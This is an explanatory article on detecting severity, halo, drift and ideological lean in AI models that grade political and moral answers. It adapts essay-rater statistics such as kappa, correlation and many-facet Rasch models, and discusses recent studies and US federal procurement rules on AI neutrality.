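# Detecting and correcting judge severity and ideological bias when AI grades value-laden answers

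## AI judges, contested questions and what is known about human essay raters

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers, most of them written by other language models, against a rubric, a written account of what earns each score. A developer puts the question, the answer and the rubric into one prompt, and the judge returns a number, sometimes with a sentence or two of reasons. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each score the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which produced 108,800 scores. Human raters would need months and a large budget for the same work, and developers usually use AI judges to save time and money and to grade more answers.

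Developers now put political and moral answers through the same procedure, but those scores are harder to check. Suppose two answers discuss whether a city should cap rents, and the rubric awards 5 points for a fair account of the main positions. The first answer opens with economists' warning that caps discourage building, and adds near the end that they keep sitting tenants in their homes. The second opens with the tenants and leaves building for later. Every sentence in both may be true. A reader who worries most about eviction gives the first answer a 3 because it treats the tenants as an afterthought, while a reader who worries most about the housing shortage gives it a 5. The two readers disagree about what matters, and so about what a fair account should put first, and they cannot settle that by checking a register, as they could if they disagreed about how many rent-capped flats the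 city has.

Value-laden answers are answers to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ. A judge can still catch a false statement in one, but there is no answer key for the rest of the score. A developer who wants to test a model on thousands of political prompts therefore needs each answer read and graded, and an AI judge is the cheapest way to do that.

### Who relies on the scores

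Developers use the scores to compare models. In November 2025, Anthropic published results from an automated test of political even-handedness (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The top three scores are within three points of each other, a gap small enough that the scoring method could have produced it.

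Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and does not fix the violation must pay the cost of removing the model.

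Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every new federal contract for a language model must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies. An agency that wants more assurance may ask a vendor for the methods and results of its bias evaluations. The memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply it there too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

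As of late 2026 the rule is in force, and agencies are still working it into their contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) passed it on to its buyers in May. On October 20 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and sent out template contract language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has softened its wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that its new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments, and requires "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The clause still lets the government run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October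 19, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Neither the order nor Vought's memo specifies how to score neutrality. Anyone who automates the assessment of free-text answers will very probably use an AI judge, and a vendor could then lose a contract because the judge was harsh or partisan.

### How essay marking came to study the rater

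Examiners faced this problem long before computers. In 1890 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that competitive examinations had an "element of chance" because a candidate's mark depended partly on who read the script. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect after finding that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more closely than he thought the qualities themselves could.

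For most of the century the standard response was to have several people mark the same scripts and report how well they agreed. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), a survey of this research, lists the weaknesses of that approach. Different agreement measures can lead to contradictory conclusions from the same data. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. And an examination board can't tell from a single figure for the whole group which rater is harsh.

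John Michael Linacre's 1989 facet model estimates each rater's severity alongside the essay's quality and the task's difficulty. In two long surveys published in 2003 and 2004, Carol Myford and Edward Wolfe catalogued the errors raters make and explained how to detect each one with Linacre's model. Eckes followed with a textbook. By then the field had largely stopped seeing raters as instruments that read off a score. In Eckes's account, raters construct an evaluation from their experience, their expectations and their own reading of the scale, so some of the variation in scores comes from the raters rather than the essay.

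Eckes also distinguishes between comparing a rater with other raters and comparing a rater with benchmark scores that a group of experts has agreed on. Examination boards routinely use benchmark scores, but these are much harder to set for value-laden answers, because the experts would have to agree on the question in dispute. Most checks on AI judges therefore compare them with other raters, human or artificial, so any severity or bias those raters share is built into the check.

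### Five rater effects

Eckes defines severity, central tendency, halo and differential rater functioning. Drift is a concept from the same research tradition. Sunkavalli (2026) tested for it in *LLM Judges as Raters*, which applied the essay researchers' methods to 12 AI judges.

| Effect | Meaning | Essay example | Political example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (opposite: leniency) | A rater steadily scores lower than others on the same answers | A teacher gives a 3 wherever colleagues give a 4 | A judge gives every answer on gun control, for or against, a point less than other judges do |
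| Central tendency | A rater keeps to the middle of the scale | The best and the worst essay in the class both get a 3 | A tirade about drug laws and a careful survey of them both get a 3 |
| Halo | Scores on separate criteria move together more than the qualities they measure do | Graceful prose raises the mark for argument | A courteous tone raises an abortion answer's marks for accuracy and for coverage |
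| Drift | A rater's severity changes over time | A teacher marks harder on Friday than on Monday | After an update to the judge, the same answers on tax score half a point lower |
| Differential rater functioning | A rater's severity changes with a feature of what is rated | Essays from one school lose a point against equally good essays from another | A case for tighter borders gets a 3 and an equally good case for open ones gets a 4 |

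When the feature in the last row is political side, the effect is the judge's lean, which is how much higher it scores one side's answers than equally good answers from the other side.

Eckes reports that researchers generally consider severity the most widespread and most damaging of these effects. That makes sense for examinations, where a harsh marker can fail a student who should have passed. Severity is less damaging in a comparison of AI models if one judge scores every model's answers. If the judge takes a point off each answer, the models stay in the same order, and only claims about absolute levels ("94% even-handed") become inaccurate. An ideological lean can change the order, because it raises the scores of models whose answers favour the judge's side relative to the others.

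A teacher's severity can drift through tiredness or changing standards over a marking season, whereas a hosted AI judge can change whenever the company updates it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on student essays. Severity shifted in all five pairs, in one case by 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli could not separate changes in the model from changes in the software that serves it, but either is a problem for a user who wants stable scores. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, so ordinary checks would have given some warning. Such drift matters under the GSA clause, which gives a contractor seven days to report any material change that makes a model's output materially more biased. A developer whose judge has drifted could report a change that never happened in the model being judged, or overlook one that did.

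A lean in scores may come from something other than harshness towards one side. Wang and Engelhard (2019), in *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments*, borrow an illustration with cups of coffee that differ only in sugar. A taster can pick the sweeter of two cups, which is an impersonal judgment, or the cup they like better, which is a preference. Rubrics call for impersonal judgments, but raters sometimes score by preference instead. In earlier research on essays that pupils wrote from set passages, some raters marked an essay down for using too little of the passages and others for borrowing too much.

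Wang and Engelhard use an "unfolding" model of ratings, in which each rater has an ideal point and gives lower scores to essays further from it in either direction. They fitted the model to the scores that 20 trained raters had given 100 seventh-grade essays. It fitted the scores for ideas and organisation well, so preferences could have produced those scores, though the fit does not prove that they did. Applied to politics, the model predicts that a judge whose ideal point is a little left of centre would mark down a far-left answer and a moderately conservative one by the same amount, a pattern that a simple tally of left against right would miss.

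### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Three statistics recur in studies of raters, and each measures something different.

Correlation (*r*) measures how consistently two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding a point to every score in one set does not change the correlation.

Kappa (κ) measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. If *P* is the share of answers they score identically, and *C* is the share they would score identically by chance given how often each rater uses each score, then κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). Full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Studies of essay scoring often use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

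Root-mean-square error measures accuracy. A researcher takes the difference between each score and the trusted score for the same answer, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The result is in points on the scale, and 0 means every score matches its trusted score.

The invented scores below pull the three apart. Six answers, three from each political side, have trusted scores from 2 to 4.

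| Answer | Side | Trusted score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | left | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | left | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | right | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | right | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judge A ranks the answers correctly but scores each one a point too low. Its correlation with the trusted scores is therefore 1, and its root-mean-square error is one point. Its kappa is −0.29 because none of its scores match the trusted ones, while chance alone would produce a match on two answers in nine. This error is purely severity, and adding a point to every score corrects it.

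Judges B and C agree completely, with a correlation and kappa of 1. Both are a point off on every answer, as Judge A is. Their average score is 3, the same as the trusted average, so a check for overall severity would find nothing. But they give the left's answers 4 on average and the right's 2, while the trusted scores average 3 for each side. A developer who ran both judges and reported their perfect agreement as evidence of quality would be mistaken, because the judges share the same lean.

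Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, warn that raters can be highly consistent while sharing a bias. They add that neither kind of index can detect differences in severity. That seems slightly too strong for kappa, which does fall when one rater is harsher, as it did for Judge A. But a lower kappa doesn't show whether severity or something else caused the drop. Correlation and root-mean-square error also rest on the assumption that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which Niu and colleagues consider rarely true of rubric scores.

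Judge B's scores have a correlation of 0.63 with the trusted scores despite its lean, which would compare well with results from real judges. Sunkavalli's judges correlated with human essay scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. In Cong and colleagues' experiment on news summaries, the rank correlation between the AI judges' quality estimates and those of eight human raters was 0.37. Leaving out the smaller models raised it to 0.41. Also leaving out the five crowd workers, which left three experts, raised it to 0.69, so most of the improvement came from changing the human raters. There is at least a case for trusting experts over crowd workers on news summaries, but there are no obvious experts to trust on whether a city should cap rents.

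## Severity and halo, two errors that agreement figures miss

Judge A in the invented example scored every answer a point too low and still had a perfect correlation with the trusted scores. The formula for the correlation shows why. If *h* is the human score for an essay, *j* is the judge's score, and *h̄* and *j̄* are their averages over all the essays, then

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*j* − *j̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² · Σ(*j* − *j̄*)²]

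The formula uses the judge's scores only as differences from the judge's average. Subtracting a constant *c* from every score also lowers the average by *c*, so each difference stays the same: (*j* − *c*) − (*j̄* − *c*) = *j* − *j̄*.

Suppose human markers give three essays 500, 600 and 700 out of 1,000, and a judge gives them 520, 610 and 670. The judge's average is 600, its scores differ from that average by −80, 10 and 70, and their correlation with the markers' scores is 0.99. A harsher judge gives each essay 150 points less, so the scores are 370, 460 and 520. The average drops to 450, but the differences from the average stay the same, and therefore so does the correlation. But if the pass mark is 600, the markers and the milder judge pass two of the essays, while the harsher judge fails all three.

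### When severity matters

A judge that consistently scores too high or too low does the most obvious harm at a pass mark, even when its scores correlate closely with the true ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained, often replacing a missing point with a sentence about something related. Over 180 answers, the judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.92. But it gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so its totals were 0.46 points too high on average. With a pass mark of six points, it got one decision in ten wrong.

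A developer might use the same kind of list to check political answers for viewpoints. An answer on rent caps that mentions landlords' repair costs could then get credit for the separate argument that caps discourage building, which would make the published coverage figure too high.

Zhu also calculated KR-20, a reliability coefficient for how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ from one another. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer who reports it as the judge's reliability is therefore mostly reporting how much the answers differ.

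Published percentages also depend on the judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges checked the work of three AI research systems against 931 criteria. They disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those cases Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it as unmet. If the reverse was true in the other 148, the percentage of criteria marked as met would be about 11 percentage points higher with Gemini 3 Flash than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same work.

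A judge's severity distorts rankings less than scores, provided that one judge does all the scoring. The judge in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) rated search results as more relevant than human assessors did, but it was equally generous to every search system. Its ranking of the systems had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. However, a harsh judge using a 1-to-5 scale may fail to rank a poor answer above a dreadful one, giving both a 1 because the scale goes no lower.

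A check on overall severity missed the lean of Judges B and C, and it can also miss differences between criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English writing test but was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. A political judge could be lenient on tone and harsh on balance in the same way. Its totals would look well calibrated, but a developer who relied on the separate scores would try to fix the wrong thing.

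### An audit of 12 judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit is the most thorough measurement of severity in AI judges so far. It covers 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, scored from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies. The other 1,400 come from four English writing tasks in ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters marked each essay independently. The 12 judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen.

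Each judge scored every essay three times. Few examination boards could afford that with human markers, but here more than 110,000 model calls cost about $460. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. Two of the main predictions failed.

On the Portuguese essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. Correlation with the human scores did not reveal this gap, because it was similar across the judges (0.47 to 0.56). Llama 3.3's correlation was 0.50 and Sonnet 4.6's was 0.53, so a developer choosing between the two by correlation would have picked Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge in the study.

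Repeated scoring did not help. By Sunkavalli's criterion, nine of the 12 judges were already consistent enough with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. Averaging several runs reduces random variation in a judge's scores but does not correct a consistent shift in them.

The Portuguese collection has only one pooled human score per essay, from websites that correct practice essays, so the zero point is uncertain, but the distances between judges do not depend on it. The English essays offer a better human comparison. The two trained raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the task, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times what the human pair implied.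 Some of the difference may arise because the humans had trained for the task, while the judges worked from a condensed scoring guide.

Severity this large makes pass/fail decisions unreliable. Sunkavalli took one trained rater's scores as the standard on an English task with a pass mark of 4 out of 6. By that standard, the other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays, while the median AI judge wrongly failed 66%.

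The wording of the rubric also affects severity. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English rubric changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation. Severity therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and a developer who measures it on essays can't assume the same figure applies to political answers.

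### Other comparisons with human raters

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, found human raters less uniform. Ten models and two certified examiners scored 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 American college students on a scale from 0 to 6. A facet model then measured each rater's severity in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A rater who is one logit harsher than another has 37% of the other's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores.

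Gemini 2.0 was by far the harshest, at 1.25 logits. The other nine models ranged from −0.37 (ChatGPT 3.5, the most lenient) to 0.50 (OpenAI's o1). The two certified examiners used the same rubric but were 0.61 logits apart, at −0.20 and −0.81, so trained pairs are evidently not always as close as those in the English essay collection. The gap shrank to 0.08 when the examiners scored three separate traits instead of giving one overall mark.

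Agreement was a poor guide to severity here as well. On one of the email tasks, Gemini 2.0's weighted kappa with one examiner was 0.72. Gemini 1.5 was much closer to neutral, at 0.23 logits, but its kappa was only 0.44. The study is small, its models are old, and one of the examiners also supplied the models with training examples. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), Jiao, Song and Lee warn against using the study to rank models.

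Newer judges are still harsh on many tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters on seven sets of graded material, including learner essays, chatbot conversations and assistant replies. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower scores than the humans on average. For the learner essays, GPT-5.6 Luna gave exactly the human score 14% of the time, while a single human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time.

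The human raters had each dataset's original instructions, while the judges had rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, so some of the gap may come from unwritten conventions that the raters followed. Rating "balance" in a political answer probably depends more on such conventions than rating grammar does. A developer also can't assume that a judge will be harsh, since the judges that checked science answers and search results were both lenient.

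### Severity that changes with quality

Unlike the constant severity discussed so far, severity in Sunkavalli's Portuguese data varied with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. If that pattern is real, the judges compress the scale, scoring weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Correlation can't reveal uniform compression, because halving every judge score's distance from the average halves both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

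Part of the pattern would appear even with perfect judges. The "strongest" essays are the ones with the highest human scores, and some of those scores are high because a marker was generous. A judge that scored each essay's true quality would therefore tend to give these essays lower scores than the human markers did. Because of the same effect, regression to the mean, it would tend to give the weakest essays higher scores.

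The English essays allowed a cleaner test because each had two independent human scores. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and measured each judge's distance from the second rater's, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. Compression remained on two of the four tasks, where all 11 judges scored more harshly as quality rose. A control comparison between the two human raters showed the opposite trend, so the sorting did not create the effect. A third task showed no compression. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the judges scored more leniently as quality rose.

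Score compression occurs on some tasks, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. It makes AI models look more alike than they are. A model that gives one-sided answers and a model that treats a dispute thoroughly would get scores that are too close together, and adding a constant to both scores would not restore the gap.

### Severity that changes with the version

The table gives Sunkavalli's results on the Portuguese essays for the five version changes mentioned earlier. Negative severity means the judge scored below the human reference.

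| Older → newer judge | Severity, in points | Shift | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
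| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

(The shifts are calculated from unrounded figures.) No correlation changed by more than 0.03. Weighted kappa, which depends partly on the level of the scores, changed considerably for two pairs. For the Llama pair, it held steady while severity shifted by 71 points. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift severity but leave weighted kappa unchanged, and that prediction failed for the five pairs taken together.

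The shifts follow no predictable trend. Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points harsher with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years of equally good essays would report that scores fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of a judge by ranking the 12 judges by weighted kappa, removing each one's severity and ranking them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well within the 0.107 or so that could arise by chance when the corrections were randomly reshuffled. The judges' kappas ran from 0.18 to 0.38, so the test could have detected only reversals that were large relative to that range. It is therefore weak evidence that severity is harmless when choosing a judge.

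The result is also about ranking judges, so it doesn't show whether severity distorts a ranking of essays or AI models. That depends on which judge scored which essays or models. If Sonnet 4.6 scores one company's model and Llama 3.3 scores a rival's, the whole difference in severity between the two judges becomes part of the gap between the models' scores.

### True and illusory halo

Halo is harder to measure than severity because scores on separate criteria should correlate to some extent. Someone who organises an essay well usually argues well too. Researchers call this genuine overlap true halo, and any excess caused by the rater illusory halo. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three causes of illusory halo. A general impression may affect every score, one striking feature may dominate the scoring, or the rater may not properly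 distinguish the criteria. A judge of political answers could make any of these errors, by favouring an answer's conclusion, by giving too much weight to a courteous opening, or by treating "balance" and "tone" as the same thing.

The plain correlation between criteria mixes true and illusory halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a facet model to predict each score from quality, severity and difficulty, then measured halo in the standardised residuals. A standardised residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, divided by the expected spread of that difference.

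Suppose the model predicts 3.2 for accuracy, 3.0 for tone and 2.6 for balance, and the judge gives the answer 4 on all three. All three residuals are positive, and on another answer all three may be negative. If this happens often, the residuals for different criteria correlate across answers, and the average of those correlations measures halo. When the average is near zero, a higher score than predicted on one criterion does little to predict whether the others will also be higher than predicted.

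Eckes and Jin instead used a model that sorts raters into those who show illusory halo and those who don't. It identifies raters who score as if every criterion were equally difficult, so it can't work if the criteria really are equally difficult. They applied it to two sets of scores from a German language examination. In one set, the model flagged three of 12 raters but fitted the data no better than a model without halo.

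### A halo finding that reversed

Sunkavalli got two opposite answers from the residual measure. One was that AI judges seemed to show more halo than trained human raters. The judges' average halo was 0.26 on the Portuguese essays. The human raters' pooled value was 0.15 across two sets of English essays, with values near zero on one set and 0.26 on the other. The pre-registered rule required the judges to exceed the humans by more than 0.10, and they cleared that margin by 0.016.

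But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one facet model to the judges and humans together. The result reversed, with the humans showing more halo than the median judge. On the first set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, and the two humans had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

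The human raters' scores had not changed, and their halo rose only because the model now included the AI judges. A likely reason is that the model estimates each essay's quality from everyone's scores. When the only raters are two humans, an impression they share becomes part of the estimated quality and does not show up in the residuals. Once 11 AI judges outnumber them, a human with a higher overall opinion of an essay than the judges gets positive residuals on every trait. The measure counts this disagreement about the essay as halo.

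If this explanation is right, the second comparison was biased against the humans and doesn't show that AI judges have less halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and adds that the second check came only after a reviewer objected to the first result. The same weakness would affect a panel of political judges. A conservative judge on a mostly progressive panel could appear to have a strong halo only because it valued different answers.

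### One criterion at a time

A simple way to reduce halo is to score each criterion in a separate call. When a judge scores five criteria in one call, the earlier scores are in its context when it produces the later ones. Sunkavalli had the six cheapest judges rescore 125 essays with a separate call for each criterion. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was small and was not part of the pre-registered plan.

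It does match an older experiment with people. In Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, four groups of 40 raters scored 2,000 pupils' essays on one trait per group, while a fifth group of 40 scored all four traits. The correlations between traits ran from 0.42 to 0.63 when different people scored each trait, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same people scored all of them. Exact agreement between raters differed by at most three percentage points on any trait, so a board that monitored only agreement would not have noticed the halo.

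Separate scoring does not remove every shared influence. Lai and colleagues found signs of a common impression even among raters who each scored a single trait. An AI judge has a further disadvantage because the same model reads the same answer in every call. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their judges with both separate and combined scoring, and found that separate calls did little for accuracy and changed none of their main conclusions.

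Some evidence suggests that judges can distinguish between criteria. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined the internal states of two open-weight models as they scored news summaries one criterion at a time. The internal features that tracked experts' ratings differed from criterion to criterion. The experts also distinguished between the criteria, while crowd workers scored them almost interchangeably. For fluency, however, both judges' reported scores tended to fall as the experts' ratings rose, even though the judges' internal features predicted those ratings fairly well. A judge may therefore contain the right information about a criterion but still report the wrong score.

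*JudgeProfile* (2026) puts a rough limit on how much a judge's overall preference affects its verdicts on particular attributes. Nineteen AI judges chose the better of two answers and also compared the answers on each attribute. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attributes when they preferred the same answer, and on 85.9% when they preferred different answers. If overall preference determined the attribute verdicts, agreement would have fallen much further. The six-point drop may partly reflect halo, but it may also arise because judges disagreed about an attribute and therefore preferred different answers.

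### Testing a political rubric for halo

Suppose a judge scores answers about rent caps for accuracy, tone and balance in one call, and answers in favour of caps do better on all three. High correlations between the scores would not show that the judge's approval of the stance had raised them, because those answers might really be more accurate, polite and balanced.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, dealt with this problem by experiment. They filmed the same Belgian teacher giving two interviews, one warm and one cold, and showed each version to about half of 118 students. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. To check whether he had looked different in the two films, perhaps by smiling more in the warm one, they showed both without sound to other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost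 the same in each. So liking or disliking the teacher had changed how the students who heard him judged his looks.

A political version of the test can keep even more of the answer constant. The tester writes an even-handed account of rent caps and makes two copies, ending one with "On balance, the city should cap rents" and the other with "On balance, the city should not cap rents". Both copies make the same factual claims and are equally courteous. If the scores for accuracy, tone and balance all fall when the conclusion changes, the stance must have lowered them.

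The judge must also detect real faults. A judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass the test above but be useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the measured quality, and to change after a small edit that does. The invented figures below illustrate both conditions for the rubric. Each row gives the change in the judge's scores, on a 5-point scale, after one edit.

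| Edit | Accuracy | Tone | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a correct figure with a false one | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Turn a polite sentence into a sneer | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Delete the main argument against caps | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Change the conclusion from "should" to "should not" | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

This judge distinguishes between the criteria, because each fault lowers mainly the score it should. The new conclusion lowers all three scores, which indicates a halo from the stance. If the false figure had also lowered the tone and balance scores, the problem would be a more general failure to separate the criteria, regardless of politics. If the new conclusion had changed only the balance score, the more likely explanation would be that the supposedly even-handed text suited one conclusion better than the other.

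One question about rents proves little, so the test needs many topics, with texts that experts on both sides accept as even-handed. To link the effect to approval, the tester can ask the judge in a separate conversation which policy it prefers. If approval is the cause, scores on each topic should rise for the policy the judge prefers, such as rent caps or free trade. Asking the judge to explain its scores would be a poor substitute. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that their liking for the teacher had influenced their ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed his looks and accent had made them like him less.

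The tester should then repeat the whole test with a separate call for each criterion. If the accuracy gap disappears, one score was influencing the next, and separate calls are enough to fix it. If the gap remains, the judge is reacting to the stance in every call, and splitting the rubric will not help. Adding up the three scores then adds up the bias too. With the figures in the table, changing the conclusion lowers an answer's total by 1.4 points out of 15, and a reader would take the three criteria as three independent reasons to prefer the other answer.

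## Separating the judge from the answer with a facet model

An answer on rent caps that gets a 3 for balance may be mediocre, or it may be a good answer graded by a harsh judge. One score can't show which. Linacre's facet model, which extends the mathematician Georg Rasch's work on intelligence and attainment tests, separates these possibilities by analyzing many scores together. If the judge also gave low scores to answers that other judges rated highly, the answer was probably better than a 3.

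The model's equation concerns the choice between two neighbouring scores, such as a 3 and a 4:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = answer − item − judge − thresholdₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the judge gives the score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score. The logarithm is natural, so every term on the right is in logits.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a rubric for balance |
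|---|---|---|
| Answer | The quality of the answer | A survey of both sides sits higher than a tirade |
| Item | How hard it is to score well on one criterion | "Mentions the other side" is easy, "gives the other side's best argument" is hard |
| Judge | The judge's severity | A harsh judge lowers the odds of the higher score on every answer |
| Thresholdₖ | How hard the step from *k* − 1 to *k* is, compared with the other steps | Moving from 4 to 5 may take more than moving from 2 to 3 |

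The simplest scale has two scores, fail and pass, so it has only one threshold. Suppose the threshold and the item are both at 0 and the answer is at 1 logit. For a judge of severity 0, the log-odds of a pass are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. The odds are *e*¹, or 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72 / 3.72 = .73. For a judge of severity 1, the log-odds are 0, the odds are even and the probability is .50.

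An answer at 4 logits passes the same two judges with probabilities of .98 and .95. One logit of severity therefore lowers the first answer's chance of passing by 23 percentage points and the excellent answer's by only 3. A fixed deduction in points can't reproduce this difference, and it would push some scores off the end of the scale.

Software finds the values that make the actual scores most probable. It can then calculate a fair average for each answer, the score expected from a judge of average severity. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes did this for essays from a German examination, which 18 trained raters had placed on levels 2 to 5. The harshest and the most lenient rater were 4.64 logits apart. One candidate's marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but they came from the two harshest raters. The candidate's fair average was 4.84, which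 rounds to level 5. Fair averages would have moved 53 candidates, about one in six, to a different level.

### Links, an origin and a reasonable fit

The facet model can compare two judges only if shared answers link them. If two companies' judges each score only their own company's model, no statistical method can distinguish a better model from a more lenient judge.

The link can be indirect. In the German examination, one of the 18 raters marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' sets. Without those extra marks, the 17 would have formed three groups with no essays in common, and nobody could have compared raters in different groups.

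AI judges are cheap enough that every judge can score every answer, which is called a crossed design. Sunkavalli used this design and concluded that it makes the facet model convenient rather than necessary. Two ways of fitting the model and a comparison of average scores all ranked the judges in the same order of severity. A developer with a crossed design can therefore measure severity with simple averages. The facet model is still useful because it places items and thresholds on the same scale as the judges and predicts a score to compare with each actual score.

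The scale also needs a fixed origin. Adding one logit to every answer and one to every judge leaves all the differences unchanged, so both sets of estimates fit the scores equally well. Eckes set the average rater to 0, so a positive severity meant "harsher than this group's average". Under that convention, adding three very harsh judges to a panel makes all the others look more lenient. Sunkavalli set the human reference to 0 instead, so "harsh" meant harsher than that reference. Another option is to fix the answers at values from earlier human ratings. If the origin comes from the panel alone, a lean that all its judges share goes undetected, because the model counts it as answer quality.

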